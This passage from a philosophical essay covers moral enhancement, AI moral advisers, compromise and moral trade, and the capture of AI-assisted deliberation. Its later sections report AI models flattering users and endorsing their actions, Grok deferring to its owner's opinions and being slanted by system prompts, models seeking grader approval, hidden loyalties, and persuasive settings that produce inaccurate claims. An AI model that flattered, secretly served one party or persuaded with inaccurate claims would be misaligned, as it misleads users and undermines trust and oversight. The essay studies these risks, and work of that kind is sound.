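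His main objection to doing this on a large scale comes from John Stuart Mill. Everyone makes moral mistakes, and societies correct theirs because some people dissent. If a programme made nearly everyone agree with the enhancers, hardly anyone would be left to notice where the enhancers were wrong. Mill's example was Marcus Aurelius, a wise and conscientious emperor who persecuted Christians because he thought society would fall apart without a shared religion. Persson and Savulescu admit a related difficulty, which they call the bootstrapping problem, that the people who develop and select the treatments are flawed and need them too. Persson and Savulescu still think the danger of catastrophe is great enough to justify investigating the treatments.

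### Abilities that every theory is supposed to value

Schaefer prefers "indirect" enhancement, which improves how people reach moral conclusions without specifying the conclusions. In *Procedural Moral Enhancement*, Schaefer and Savulescu (2016) list six suitable abilities: logic, clear concepts, knowledge of facts, openness to revision, empathy and the avoidance of bias. Others might add sympathy, self-control and impartiality. Enhancers could avoid choosing which moral conclusions to promote if having more of these abilities were better on every moral view, but for each ability there is a view on which having more could be worse.

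Schaefer and Savulescu leave out sympathy because a wish to relieve suffering is already a moral position. The Stoic philosopher Seneca thought pity a weakness and wanted the wise to help others without sharing their distress. A utilitarian might worry that a more sympathetic doctor would give the last dose of a drug to the patient crying in front of her when it could save five people elsewhere. Empathy, which they do include, is more neutral, but a torturer can also use an understanding of what somebody else feels.

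Self-control helps people act on their considered judgments, which is an improvement only if those judgments are better than their impulses. In Mark Twain's novel, Huckleberry Finn believes that he ought to turn in his friend Jim, who has escaped from slavery, but can't bring himself to do it. With more self-control, he would have turned Jim in. Schaefer thinks such cases are rare, since people weigh more considerations when they deliberate than when they give in to temptation. But on some moral views they are common. If millions of people believed that killing pigs is fine but felt sick when they had to do it, an animal advocate would not want them to have more self-control.

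Impartiality is a virtue in a judge, but many people think it is a fault in a parent. In the *Analects*, a governor boasts of a man so upright that he testified against his father for stealing a sheep. Confucius replies that among his people, fathers and sons cover up for each other, and that uprightness consists in this. A Confucian might therefore object strongly to Persson and Savulescu's reply to Harris, who worried that moral enhancement might weaken family ties. They said that it would, to the extent that those ties lead to nepotism, and that nobody should mind.

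The reasoning abilities do somewhat better, but they also depend on the values people start with. Suppose a slave owner believes that slavery is right and also that Jim deserves his freedom. With better logic, he would see that he can't keep both beliefs, but not which one to drop. If he chooses at random, he is as likely to become a more consistent slave owner as an abolitionist. Schaefer and Savulescu reply that the other abilities would help, because a slave owner who knew more facts and understood Jim's suffering would be more likely to choose well. That seems plausible for slavery, since much of the support for it rested on racist falsehoods. It is less plausible for a dispute between totalists and critical-level theorists, who can agree on every fact. And someone who trusts in revelation may consider openness to revision a fault.

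Schaefer and Savulescu come closest to neutrality by defining bias narrowly, so that people are biased only when they give weight to something they themselves consider irrelevant. Almost everyone can want less of that. But a sincere racist considers race relevant, so removing this kind of bias wouldn't change his racism.

### Advisers and questioners

Software can help people live up to their own standards without altering their brains. *The Artificial Moral Advisor. The “Ideal Observer” Meets Artificial Intelligence* (Giubilini and Savulescu, 2017) proposes an AI adviser based on the philosopher Roderick Firth's "ideal observer", an imaginary judge who is disinterested, dispassionate and consistent. Firth's observer gives the same verdict for everyone, but the adviser would apply the user's own principles, dispassionately and consistently. For example, a woman who cares first about animal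 suffering and then about carbon emissions could ask what to order for dinner, and the adviser would check farming methods and supply chains that she has no time to study. It could also tell her when her principles conflict.

Lara and Deckers objected that such a program leaves people too passive. In *Artificial Intelligence as a Socratic Assistant for Moral Enhancement* (2020), they proposed one that would mainly ask questions and leave the user to reach the conclusion. It would request evidence, ask what the user means by a word, test whether the conclusion follows, check it against established ethical theories, remind the user of their limitations and help them carry out their decision.

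The adviser leaves people free to choose their principles but does much of the judging for them, whereas the Socratic assistant makes them practise judgment. The adviser is also more likely to make people dependent, because someone who gets a good answer within seconds has little reason to work one out. According to *Limitations of Computational Morality*, the philosopher Sven Nyholm thinks it is easier to use AI to act as if one had a special kind of intelligence than to become more intelligent. Similarly, someone using the adviser could make excellent choices for years without getting better at choosing.

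Neither design is fully neutral. An adviser that faithfully applied a racist's principles would help him act on them more effectively. A Socratic assistant would question him, but its designers would have to decide which beliefs need questioning. If it asked a Muslim to justify her trust in revelation but never asked an atheist to justify his trust in human rights, it would favour the atheist without stating an opinion. *Large language model attributes and perceived moral agency of artificial moral advisors* reports another criticism, that advisers assume fixed principles although people's values keep changing with experience. An adviser set up to serve a user's values at 20 might, by the time she is 40, be applying values she no longer holds.

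Landes, Voinea and Uszkai add in *Rage against the authority machines* (2024) that telling people what to do doesn't improve their motives. They think people become more disposed to act well when something inspires them, such as the example of an admirable person. A Socratic assistant might have this weakness too, since a person can win every argument with it and remain selfish.

### What people do with moral advice from AI

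People already ask chatbots for moral advice, and many like what they get. Dillion and colleagues (2025) found that Americans rated advice from GPT-4o as slightly more moral, trustworthy and thoughtful than advice from *The Ethicist*, the *New York Times* advice column. These ratings measure how good the advice seemed to the participants, who may not be good judges of moral advice.

People also follow moral advice from AI without noticing. Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl (2023) showed 767 Americans a statement from ChatGPT for or against sacrificing one life to save five, and the readers' judgments shifted towards the statement they had seen. Yet 80% said they would have judged the same way without it. ChatGPT had argued for both sides on different occasions, so the readers were not adopting a stable moral view.

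The most worrying results concern flattery. Cheng and colleagues (2025) tested 11 AI models and found that they endorsed users' actions about 50% more often than other people did. They also ran two experiments with 1,604 participants, some of whom discussed a real conflict from their own lives. Participants who talked to a flattering AI became more convinced that they were right and less willing to make amends. They also trusted the AI more and were more willing to use it again. If companies train their models on users' approval, they will tend to produce something close to the opposite of a Socratic assistant. This problem doesn't depend on any disputed moral theory, because the AI was agreeing with people whatever they had done.

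None of these experiments followed people long enough to measure a loss of moral skill. For a comparison from medicine, Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied Polish doctors who had begun using AI to spot growths during colonoscopies. When the doctors worked without it, they found at least one precancerous growth in 22% of patients, down from 28% before they began using AI. Other changes at the clinics might explain part of the drop. Moral judgment may also fade differently, since people still face moral choices at home and at work even if they consult an AI about some of them. A proper test would give one group an adviser and another a Socratic assistant for a year, then take both away and compare how well the two groups reason about unfamiliar cases.

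### From one person to a whole society

Better motives can have bad effects when other people respond to them. Douglas imagines two fishermen, Jack and Jim, who agree to limit their catch so that the fish can recover. Jim is selfish and can tell what kind of person Jack is. His payoffs are:

| Jack's motives | Jim keeps the agreement | Jim overfishes | Jim's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad, so Jack overfishes | 5 | 1 | keeps it |
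| Good, so Jack keeps the agreement | 10 | 11 | overfishes |

By becoming a better person, Jack gives Jim a reason to cheat. If the payoffs were slightly different, Jack's improvement would lead Jim to cooperate, and Douglas doesn't expect moral enhancement to increase cheating overall. But a country that became more trusting through reflection couldn't be sure whether its neighbours would respond by cooperating or cheating.

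Consent is harder to obtain for a society than for a judge who wants to be fair, and many people would refuse. Douglas cites a survey about 19 traits that drugs might one day improve, in which people were least willing to enhance their empathy and kindness. Lack of consent is a strong objection to compulsory treatment and to parents choosing genes that will shape a child's motives for life, but a much weaker objection to public argument. Nobody needs their neighbours' consent to try to persuade them, and a man isn't wronged when his neighbours change their minds about meat, even if he loses an ally.

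Moral change is also harder to reverse when a whole population takes a drug than when one judge does or when people are persuaded by open argument. The judge can stop taking his drug, provided he still wants to. If a whole population took a drug that made it content with its new values, few people would want to go back, and no untreated group would remain to show what had been lost. Open argument usually leaves behind dissenters and their books, so later generations can take up the losing side again, as long as nobody has written the winning side's views into a permanent charter.

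Persuasion also gives people reasons that can be checked. *Moral enhancement and cheapened achievement* compares Alison, who spends years learning to be patient and honest, with Beth, who takes a pill and ends up with the same character. If only results matter, Beth did just as well in far less time. But Alison can explain what changed her mind, and a critic can tell her where she went wrong. Schaefer similarly argues that persuasion leaves people in control, because they can decide whether to accept an argument, whereas a drug acts on the brain before they can decide.

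This line doesn't separate drugs from software. The judge's drug could help him hear a defendant's reasons. Douglas also imagines a man who sets his television to flash images of poverty, too briefly for him to notice, to increase his sympathy for the poor. He consented and can switch it off, but the images give him no reasons. A chatbot that flatters its users or wears them down is more like that television than like a conversation with Socrates, because it influences them without giving them reasons.

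## Whether moral certainty makes compromise harder

When one side wins an open argument, it has to decide how to treat the dissenters. If the winners have doubts, they have a moral reason to leave the dissenters some room, because the dissenters may be right. Successful reflection could remove that reason by removing the doubts. If people thought for a century and became sure of different conclusions, they might share power less willingly than they did when they were all unsure.

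People also compromise for pragmatic reasons, for example because they want a stable society or might lose a fight. The philosopher Simon May argues that all good reasons to compromise are pragmatic, and that disagreement never gives anyone a principled reason to accept less than the policy they think best. *How moral disagreement may ground principled moral compromise* argues that disagreement can give such a reason. If May is right, a group that is certain of its values and too powerful to lose has hardly any reason to compromise.

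### When a strong group prefers to fight

Suppose two groups hold rival moral views. Each has a plan for the future that is worth 1 by its own standard and 0 by the other's, and a compromise would be worth 0.7 by both. The stronger group expects to win a conflict 80% of the time, and fighting costs it 0.05. If it is certain of its view, it values conflict at

0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0 − 0.05 = 0.75

and fights. Now suppose that it has 60% credence in its own view and 40% in the other group's. Winning is then worth only 0.6 in expectation, and losing is worth 0.4, because the other plan may be the right one. The group values conflict at

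0.8 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.4 − 0.05 = 0.51

and compromises. It would need a credence of about 92% in its own view before it preferred to fight.

If the groups are equally strong, even a group that is certain of its moral view values conflict at only 0.5 − 0.05 = 0.45, so it takes the compromise. The table gives the value of conflict in other cases. The group fights when that value is above 0.7.

| Credence in its own view | 50% chance of winning | 80% chance | 95% chance |
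|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.45 | 0.51 | 0.54 |
| 90% | 0.45 | 0.69 | 0.81 |
| 100% | 0.45 | 0.75 | 0.90 |

At even odds, the group's confidence makes no difference. In this model, certainty does harm mainly where power is unequal, and the weaker group bears nearly all of that harm. When the certain group fights at 80% odds, it gains 0.05 compared with the compromise. If the fight itself takes 0.05 from the weaker group too, that group expects 0.2 − 0.05 = 0.15, which is 0.55 less than under the compromise.

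Whether the strong group's doubt helps the weaker group depends on which other views the strong group finds plausible. Suppose its other 40% of credence is in a third view, on which both plans and the compromise are worthless. It then values conflict at 0.8 × 0.6 − 0.05 = 0.43 and the compromise at 0.6 × 0.7 = 0.42, so it narrowly prefers to fight. Similarly, a ruler who is unsure whether pleasure matters more than knowledge may have no doubt that neighboring heretics are wrong.

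### People who treat an issue as moral

*The Psychology of Moral Conviction* (Skitka, Hanson and colleagues, 2021) reviews research on moral conviction, which is close to moral certainty. People hold an attitude with moral conviction when they see it as grounded in a fundamental distinction between right and wrong. This differs from high confidence. An economist can be 99% sure of a forecast without any moral feeling about it, and a voter can have a strong moral conviction about abortion and still admit to some doubt. But people tend to regard their moral convictions as objectively true, much like facts.

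*Moral Obstinacy in Political Negotiations* (Delton, DeScioli and Ryan, 2020) reports three experiments in which people bargained over political policies with real payoffs at stake. Those who held their position with moral conviction bargained more aggressively and compromised less with someone they thought disagreed. *No Compromise* (Ryan, 2017) reports three other studies, in which people with moralised attitudes opposed compromises, punished politicians who made them and gave up material gains, on both economic and non-economic issues. According to Pacific Standard's *Why Political Compromise Is So Hard*, the best predictors of refusing to compromise were holding an extreme position and believing that the issue was one of right and wrong. How important or personally relevant people found the issue mattered less.

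The group in the worked example fights only when it expects to gain from it. People who give up their own gains to avoid a compromise aren't making that calculation, so moral conviction might lead to conflict even between equals.

Moral certainty also makes people care less about fair procedures, which many schemes for peaceful disagreement rely on. In one experiment that Skitka and colleagues describe, only some participants had a say in a group decision about a donation to a charity. Among those with strong convictions about abortion, having a say made no difference to whether they thought the choice of charity was fair. They cared only whether the charity's aims matched their position. In another study, people who were convinced of a defendant's guilt thought his death equally fair whether a vigilante had killed him or the state had executed him after a fair trial. People with strong convictions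 who lose out may therefore reject a charter for space, however carefully they were consulted.

Moral conviction has advantages too. People with it resist pressure to conform to a majority, vote more and do more volunteer work for their cause. A society without moral conviction would probably have fewer of the dissenters that Mill thought societies needed to correct their mistakes.

Most of these findings are correlations, but some experiments have changed how moralised people's attitudes are. In *Moral Frames Are Persuasive and Moralize Attitudes*, researchers gave more than 4,700 American adults texts about crime-surveillance technology or hiring algorithms. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Moral Gridlock?*, one text on surveillance made a moral argument about threats to privacy, another made a practical argument about cost, and a third was neutral. Both kinds of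 argument turned people against the technologies. The moral arguments also made people's attitudes more moralised and could make them less willing to compromise, while the practical arguments made their attitudes less moralised.

So a debate about costs may leave people more willing to compromise than a debate about principles. This is awkward for defenders of moral reflection, because such reflection can hardly avoid principles. But the participants read one-sided texts, which is very different from discussing an issue with opponents for months.

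Moral education can also lead people to treat a personal preference as a matter of principle. Skitka and colleagues describe three studies by Feinberg and others that followed people through a psychology course emphasising animal welfare, or through several sessions of videos about the suffering that meat production causes. Many participants came to see eating meat as a moral issue, although some reacted against the message and moralised meat-eating less. An animal advocate would welcome the main result, even if it made meals with relatives more difficult.

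Some evidence suggests that the link between moral conviction and intolerance is weaker when people are in a mindful state and stronger when a demanding task occupies their minds. The intolerance may therefore be partly automatic, and people with time to think might control it. Skitka and colleagues say that psychologists know much less about how attitudes lose their moral character than about how they acquire it. The voters in Fishkin's *America in One Room* moved closer together on policy, but people can do that and still refuse to bargain over their remaining differences.

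### Deals that require no doubt

People who are completely certain of their values can still make deals. In *Moral Trade*, Ord (2015) uses "moral trade" to mean trade that is possible because people's moral views differ. In his example, Victoria is a vegetarian who cares most about animals, and Paul eats meat but gives 10% of his income to fight global poverty. They agree that Paul will stop eating meat and Victoria will give 1% of her income to the poor. Each makes a small sacrifice for something the other cares about a great deal, and each thinks the world is better for it, even though neither has to change their views on animals or poverty.

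Opponents can trade too. Rebecca plans to give $1,000 to a charity that defends gun rights, and Christopher plans to give $1,000 to one that campaigns for gun control. Their donations would largely cancel out, so they agree to send all $2,000 to Oxfam, which they both like. The deal can work even if each is overconfident. If each thinks their own side's campaigners are twice as effective as the other side's, each sees the original plan as equivalent to a net $500 for their own campaign. Each will then prefer the deal as long as they think a dollar to Oxfam does more than a quarter as much good as a dollar to their campaign.

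A trade has to leave both parties better off, and the compromise in the worked example does not. Fighting gives the strong, certain group 0.75 and the weak group 0.15, while the compromise gives them 0.7 each, so the strong group refuses. Ord points out that people in this position can often still agree on a lottery or a side payment. Suppose the two groups agree to a 20% chance of carrying out the strong group's plan and an 80% chance of the compromise. The strong group then expects 0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.76, and the weak group expects 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56, so both do better than they would by fighting. The strong group's certainty now leaves the weak group 0.14 below the compromise, about a quarter of the 0.55 it would lose in a conflict.

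For this to work, the strong group must keep its word if it loses the lottery. Ord considers lack of trust the main practical obstacle to moral trade. Victoria needs to know that Paul has given up meat and that he wouldn't have done so anyway. The second is harder to check because Paul may not know himself. Moral trade could also create perverse incentives, since someone who thinks animals don't matter might start eating meat in the hope that a vegetarian will pay him to stop.

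Some moral views make people better trading partners than others do. Someone who thinks breaking a promise is always wrong can't agree to do anything else she considers forbidden, but others can rely on her to keep her agreements. On most forms of consequentialism, people should break a deal if nobody can enforce it and their reputation won't suffer. If reflection turned everyone into a consistent consequentialist, they might see more possible trades but find it harder to trust one another to carry them out.

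### Which views combine well

Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* applies moral trade to the distant future. Suppose most people want a pleasant, familiar utopia, and a small minority are totalists. The majority could have the Milky Way, and the totalists could have every other galaxy within reach. Both would get almost everything they want, because the majority has little use for the galaxies it gives up.

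Different views can also share the same resources. Hedonists want bliss, and others might care mainly about wisdom. If each group controlled half of the resources and used them separately, each would get half of what it could get with all of them. But suppose beings who are both blissful and wise are 90% as good, by either standard, as beings designed for that standard alone. If the groups devoted everything to creating such beings, each would get 90%. Moorhouse and MacAskill call such a shared product a "hybrid good".

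Moorhouse and MacAskill are much less hopeful about bargains between linear views, which value each additional galaxy as much as the last. Suppose two groups with such views each control half the resources and have a precise idea of the best use of matter. A hybrid of the two uses might be only 5% as good by either standard, so each group would do better to use its own half alone. With so little to gain from trade, the amount a linear view achieves depends mostly on the share of resources its holders start with. Moorhouse and MacAskill roughly guess that if altruists make up 1% of everybody, they would make up about 10% of people with approximately linear preferences.

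People with very similar views may gain the least from compromise. In one example, Annie and Bob both think worship is supremely important but worship different gods, while Claudia cares mostly about the environment. Annie can probably bargain well with Claudia, perhaps by worshipping in a way that doesn't damage forests. She can offer Bob little, because they want the same resources for rival purposes and both deny that anyone can worship two gods at once. Two hedonists who disagree about which experience is best could be in the same position.

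Reflection could therefore make compromise harder without making anyone more certain. Moorhouse and MacAskill think it plausible that reflecting with the help of superintelligent AI would lead many more people to adopt linear views. If reflection also made people's views similar but not identical, some people who could have bargained easily would instead compete, like Annie and Bob.

### Threats between people with different values

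Knowing what other people value also makes it possible to threaten them. Suppose Bob cares a lot about animals and Alice doesn't. Alice could commit to mistreating many animals unless Bob gives her some of his resources. If he refuses, the animals suffer, and if he agrees, Alice uses the resources for things he considers worthless. Either way, Bob will probably think the world is worse than if Alice had never existed, whereas in a moral trade both parties are glad to have met.

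Threats matter most on views where bad things weigh more heavily than good ones. Suppose people use 1% of all resources to carry out threats and 99% to create good things. If a unit of resources spent on threats does as much harm as a unit spent on good things does good, the total is 0.99 − 0.01 = 0.98, and little is lost. If it does 100 times as much harm, the total is 0.99 − 1 = −0.01, and the future is worse than nothing. The weighting might come from a moral view that gives priority to suffering, or from the fact that some terrible things take far fewer resources to make than anything good enough to compensate for them.

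The same problem arises if there is a limit to how much value good things can add to the world and if bad things count separately. A vast civilisation would soon reach that limit, and more happiness could then not make up for the threats that people carried out.

Threats can do damage even if nobody carries them out. Moorhouse and MacAskill suggest that people with the correct moral view may be less willing to threaten others, and so could lose most of their resources to people with fewer scruples. They think a legal system might prevent the worst threats, but doubt that everyone would agree to one or that it would last. They say they haven't studied the subject closely, and that researchers publish little about it because learning about threats can make threats more likely.

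Certainty can make threats worse. If Alice thinks there is a 10% chance that animals matter morally, she has some reason not to carry out her threat, and Bob has some reason to doubt that she will. If reflection convinces her that animals don't matter at all, she loses that reason. But reflection might instead convince her that they do matter.

### How reflection could make bargaining easier

Reflection could easily make people less confident in their moral views, not more, as the worry about certainty assumes. Bostrom (2009) thinks people seem overconfident about their moral beliefs, and the main lesson Wei Dai drew from careful philosophy was how little anyone knows about what to value. In the worked example, a fall in credence from 100% to 90% lowers the strong group's value for conflict from 0.75 to 0.69, which is enough for it to accept the compromise.

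Better reasoning should also help people find deals. Forethought expects that superintelligent AI delegates could spend enormous amounts of time looking for arrangements that benefit everyone, and could make unbreakable contracts. Such contracts would solve much of Ord's problem of trust, though Victoria could not learn from them what Paul would have done without the deal.

People have tried to build institutions for moral trade. In the US presidential elections of 2000 and 2004, websites matched voters who wanted to swap votes. A supporter of Ralph Nader in a closely contested state could vote for Al Gore, while a Gore supporter in a safe state voted for Nader. A federal appeals court later ruled that vote swapping was legal. In 2012 a site called Repledge planned to match donations to the two main parties and send the money to charity instead, but it closed before anyone could trade, presumably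 because of unresolved legal questions.

The rules for making collective decisions matter as much as the deals. Under simple majority rule, a majority could ban something that hardly affects its members but matters enormously to a minority. A society that took the time to develop better rules might protect such minorities without changing anyone's values.

Waiting can also make bargaining harder. Many people today would be satisfied with a comfortable life for themselves and their families, so others could easily win their agreement. Moorhouse and MacAskill warn that once these people are rich enough to have that, their remaining wants may be linear, and so harder to satisfy. Some deals are also better made early because the balance of power may change. In the worked example, two equally strong groups will agree to the compromise now, but if one of them later has a 95% chance of winning,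 it may refuse.

### Compromise inside one decision-maker

A single person or AI system with moral doubts can use bargaining to decide what to do. Bostrom sketched this idea, developed with Ord, as a "parliamentary model", and Newberry and Ord (2021) set it out in more detail in *The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty*. Each moral theory that a person finds plausible gets delegates in an imaginary parliament, in proportion to the person's credence in it. The delegates negotiate and then vote.

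In Newberry and Ord's example, Kira is choosing between pork pie, linguine with clams and lentil curry. She would enjoy the pie most and the curry least. She has 40% credence that only human welfare matters, 30% that the welfare of pigs matters too but that of clams is negligible, 10% that all animals matter, and 20% that eating pork is always forbidden. If she followed the theory she finds most likely, she would eat the pie, although she is 60% sure that this is wrong. If she chose the dish she thinks most likely to be permissible, she would eat the linguine, to which she gives a 50% chance. Newberry and Ord think her parliament would probably choose the curry. Few delegates would rank it first, but none strongly objects to it.

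The delegates have a reason to compromise because they believe that each option's chance of winning equals its share of the votes. Even a theory's delegates who make up only 10% of the parliament then seem to have a 10% chance of getting their way, so the others have a reason to offer them something. The parliament actually adopts whichever option gets the most votes, so that an unpopular option can't win by luck, but the delegates don't know this.

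A parliament also limits the power of theories that would dominate an expected value calculation even at a tiny credence. If Kira gave a tiny credence to a theory on which killing an insect is as bad as killing a person, that theory would have very few delegates, however high its stakes.

Newberry and Ord admit that this protection has drawbacks. Suppose three theories each have a third of the delegates. One ranks the options A, B, C, another B, C, A, and the last C, A, B. Two thirds of the delegates then prefer A to B, two thirds prefer B to C, and two thirds prefer C to A, so the choice depends on which pair comes up for a vote. A parliament that makes decisions one at a time can also make a series of choices that every theory considers worse than some other series. Settling everything in one bargain would avoid this but would be too complicated to work out. No one knows the best rules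 for such a parliament either, and finding them may be about as hard as designing an ideal government.

Dale and Saad favour a parliamentary approach to giving AI systems values. Rival groups might more readily accept an AI that bargained among their views than one that served whichever group won. But if each theory's number of delegates depends on the AI's credence in it, the compromise would end once the AI became certain of one theory, because every other theory would lose its delegates.

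To avoid this, the designers could allot seats by the number of citizens who hold each view, and keep that allotment whatever the AI later concluded. A minority would then keep its seats even if the AI found its arguments hopeless. A realist might object that this gives permanent seats to views known to be wrong. A group that expected to win the argument would also have little reason to agree to the allotment. It is probably best proposed while the groups are about equally strong, when even a group certain of its view would rather compromise than fight.

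## Whether those who control AI tools could steer moral deliberation

Whoever sets up a parliament of moral theories also decides how to count the citizens who hold each view, which motion comes first and when to vote, and could use any of these powers to get the result they want. Capture occurs when the people who control the tools or rules of a deliberative process steer it on purpose. A few companies now control tools with enormous reach. CTV News reports that OpenAI passed a billion active users less than four years after it launched ChatGPT, and the company reported 1.2 billion a week in its *DevDay 2026 Recap* (September 2026).

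A chatbot can also slant a discussion without anyone intending it. If its training text contains far more from Americans than from Nigerians, its moral advice might be more American too. A chatbot that flatters its users slants the discussion toward whatever view each user brings. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* found that four models' verdicts on everyday disputes changed a great deal when the researchers retold a dispute from another person's point of view. If each side tells its own story and hears that it is right, the two sides move apart, whereas someone who captures a deliberation wants people with different views to reach the same conclusion.

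Intention can be hard to establish. In *Grok*, Willison (2025) asked xAI's chatbot Grok 4 for a one-word answer on whether it supported Israel or Palestine. Before answering, it searched the social network X for what Elon Musk, the company's owner, had posted on the subject. According to xAI's explanation, which Willison (2025) quoted a few days later, the model reasoned that an AI has no opinions of its own and looked for the company's or Musk's instead. xAI then changed the model's instructions. If the explanation is right, the model deferred to its owner though no one had told it to. This behavior would have become capture if xAI had noticed it and left it alone because the answers were convenient.

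### Where someone could steer

Those who control AI tools could first steer moral deliberation by choosing the training data. Under a technical standard that a Chinese government committee issued in 2024, developers should sample each source of text and drop the source if more than 5% of the sample is illegal or harmful, a category that includes calls to overthrow the political system. Users can't easily notice the effect, because nothing in a model's answers shows that an argument was left out of its training data.

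Developers also have people or other AI systems grade a model's answers during training, so whoever chooses the graders has some control over its moral advice. Højmark and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, studied whether models learn to seek the grader's approval. A model that adopts a coding style because it believes its grader prefers it may be trying to please the grader, or may assume that users want the same thing. To tell these apart, the researchers taught versions of OpenAI's o3 model that the grader wanted one thing and the users or developers another. Versions from later in training sided more with the grader. A model that seeks its graders' approval would tend to repeat their moral opinions, whatever its published principles were, even if nobody intended this. Researchers at Forethought and elsewhere also study the risk of hidden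 loyalties, where a model secretly serves one person or organisation while appearing to serve everyone.

Many companies write down principles for a model's character. Anthropic's principles for its Claude models, which Bentham's Bulldog quotes with approval, treat ethics as an open inquiry. If there is a true, universal ethics, Claude should follow it. If not, Claude should follow any consensus that humanity's moral traditions would reach as they grew. If there is no such consensus either, it should follow ideals of honesty, harmlessness and care, as people committed to those ideals would refine them. These principles are about as neutral as such a document can be, but someone who thinks revelation has settled the main moral questions would not call them neutral.

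The principles given to a model can affect users' politics even if the model never mentions politics. Lyu, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality*, gave one chatbot rule-based principles and another utilitarian ones. In their first experiment, 124 people discussed 20 moral dilemmas with one of the two. Those who talked to the rule-based chatbot became more reluctant to break moral rules, and those who talked to the utilitarian one gave more weight to consequences. Both changes were still clear two weeks later, though the rule-based chatbot's effect had partly faded.

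In a second experiment, 274 Americans also rated 11 proposed policies, including abortion rights, compulsory vaccination, gun restrictions and harsher interrogation of terrorists. The rule-based chatbot strengthened people's attachment to rules, which made them less willing to vote for each of the 11. The utilitarian chatbot had no clear effect on their votes. Lyu and colleagues estimated only the effect through people's moral leanings, so the result doesn't show that overall support fell by the same amount. Every policy was new, and people who think about rules may prefer to leave things as they are. A company that chose cautious-sounding principles could favour the status quo without seeing this as political.

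An operator can act much faster by changing the system prompt, the instructions that the model receives before each conversation. The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok’s answers* describes a test in which the Times asked Grok 41 political questions under the successive prompts that xAI had used in 2025. In May, Grok declined to say whether the left or the right had been more violent since 2016. In June, Musk complained about an answer in which Grok called right-wing violence deadlier, and promised to fix it. By 6 July, xAI had instructed Grok in the prompt to be "politically incorrect", and Grok answered that the left was associated with more violent incidents.

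By 11 July, Grok's answers had moved to the right on more than half of the questions. FlowingData (2025) quotes the newspaper's finding that about a third had moved to the left, mostly on social issues. A business version of Grok without these prompts gave much more neutral answers, which is good evidence that the prompts caused the slant. But xAI's control was crude. Grok praised Hitler while under instructions to be politically incorrect, and the company had to apologise.

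A tool for deliberation must also choose which arguments to show first, and a test of AI voting advice suggests that this choice could matter a lot. Bot Mutiny's *Grok, GPT Midterm Picks Split by Party, Study Finds* (2026) reports that the design studio Convovo told two models to name one candidate in each of nearly 500 US races. Grok 4.7 picked the Republican in 92% of its answers, and OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol picked the Democrat in 97%. Grok's search results included a Christian conservative voter guide for 39% of its answers. Begeek's *Une étude pointe les biais électoraux du chatbot d’Elon Musk* (2026) adds that without web access, Grok declined to choose in 27 of 30 cases. Its recommendations seem to depend heavily on what its searches find. OpenAI objected that the test used an interface for software developers and didn't reflect what people see in ChatGPT. The study doesn't show that either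 company wanted these results, but someone who did might only need to change how sources are ranked.

A less technical way to cheat is to manipulate who takes part. Suppose 45% of citizens hold a certain view. In a random assembly of 101 people, that view has about a 16% chance of a majority. But an organiser could secretly draw ten assemblies, each of which would pass any test of random selection, and announce only the most favourable. The chance that at least one of the ten has a majority for the view is 1 − 0.84¹⁰, or about 82%.

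The rule for ending debate matters just as much. For example, a large assembly might start out evenly split, with one member changing sides each day, equally likely to go either way. If the debate must end on day 100, each side has a 46% chance of being ahead, and there is an 8% chance of a tie. But if a chair who favors one side can end the debate on any day up to then, there is a 92% chance that side will be ahead at some point, so the chair can double its chance of winning without changing anyone's opinion.

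Governments can put pressure on several of these points at once. China's interim rules on generative AI (2023) require public services to uphold "core socialist values". Under a 2024 standard, a model should refuse at least 95% of a set of forbidden test questions and no more than 5% of a set of permitted ones. In July 2025 President Trump signed an order, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, which calls for federal agencies to buy only models that are truthful and ideologically neutral. The order doesn't restrict what companies sell to other customers, but a company that wants government contracts may find it cheaper to train one model for all its customers.

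The Chinese rules openly prescribe conclusions, while the American order calls for neutrality and leaves officials to judge what is neutral. The order's supporters can answer that developers had already slanted their models, on purpose or not. DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026), in *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, cite research finding a left-wing slant in what models write about American politics.

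### Who gains when someone captures the process

The model of influence and resources shows why deliberation can go from a benefit to a loss if one view's supporters control the AI tools. Suppose views A, B and C start with 30%, 40% and 30% of the influence, and deliberation raises usable resources from 1 to 1.5 by preventing conflict. Suppose also that the shares stay the same if the process is honest, but that A ends up with 90% and B and C with 5% each if A's supporters control the tools.

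| View | No deliberation | Honest deliberation | Deliberation captured by A |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.30 | 0.45 | 1.35 |
| B | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.075 |
| C | 0.30 | 0.45 | 0.075 |

B's supporters should want the deliberation only if they think the chance of capture is below 38%. If they also count each unit of resources that others use as a harm of 0.3, the threshold falls to about 16%. So people with the same hopes for honest reflection can disagree about whether to begin because they differ in how much they trust the organisers.

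If people don't know who will gain control, and each view is equally likely to capture the process, C can expect (1.35 + 0.075 + 0.075)/3 = 0.5, slightly more than it would get from an honest process. If C is a linear view and sees no harm in what the others do, its supporters should prefer this lottery to an honest process. People whose aims need only a modest share of resources should strongly prefer the honest process. Capture is therefore bad for most views, but not for every view in every situation, and a group with linear values has a particular reason to try it.

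The organisers may be sincere. Someone who is certain that they know the moral truth could see a little steering as saving everyone from a terrible mistake, and if moral realism is true and they are right, the steering would make the world better. The people they steered might be grateful afterwards, as people can be after thorough indoctrination, which would make the result look like successful reflection.

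### How far chatbots can move people

The largest experiments on AI persuasion concern politics. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 76,977 British adults talk with one of 19 models about one of 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a policy before and after the conversation, which lasted nine minutes on average. Talking with GPT-4o changed opinions about 41% more than reading a 200-word message it had written. A month later, 36% to 42% of the conversation's effect remained.

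Training a model with ten times as much computing power added only about 1.6 percentage points to its persuasive effect. Two versions of GPT-4o that differed only in their later training were 3.5 points apart. Giving the model information about the user added less than one point, despite widespread fears about personalised propaganda. The most effective instruction was to offer many facts and much evidence, but this also made the models less accurate. Under that instruction, 62% of the newer GPT-4o's claims were accurate, compared with 78% under others. Hackenburg and colleagues estimate an effect of 15.9 points when everything is set for maximum persuasion, or 26.5 among people who disagreed at first. Nearly 30% of the claims made under those settings were inaccurate.

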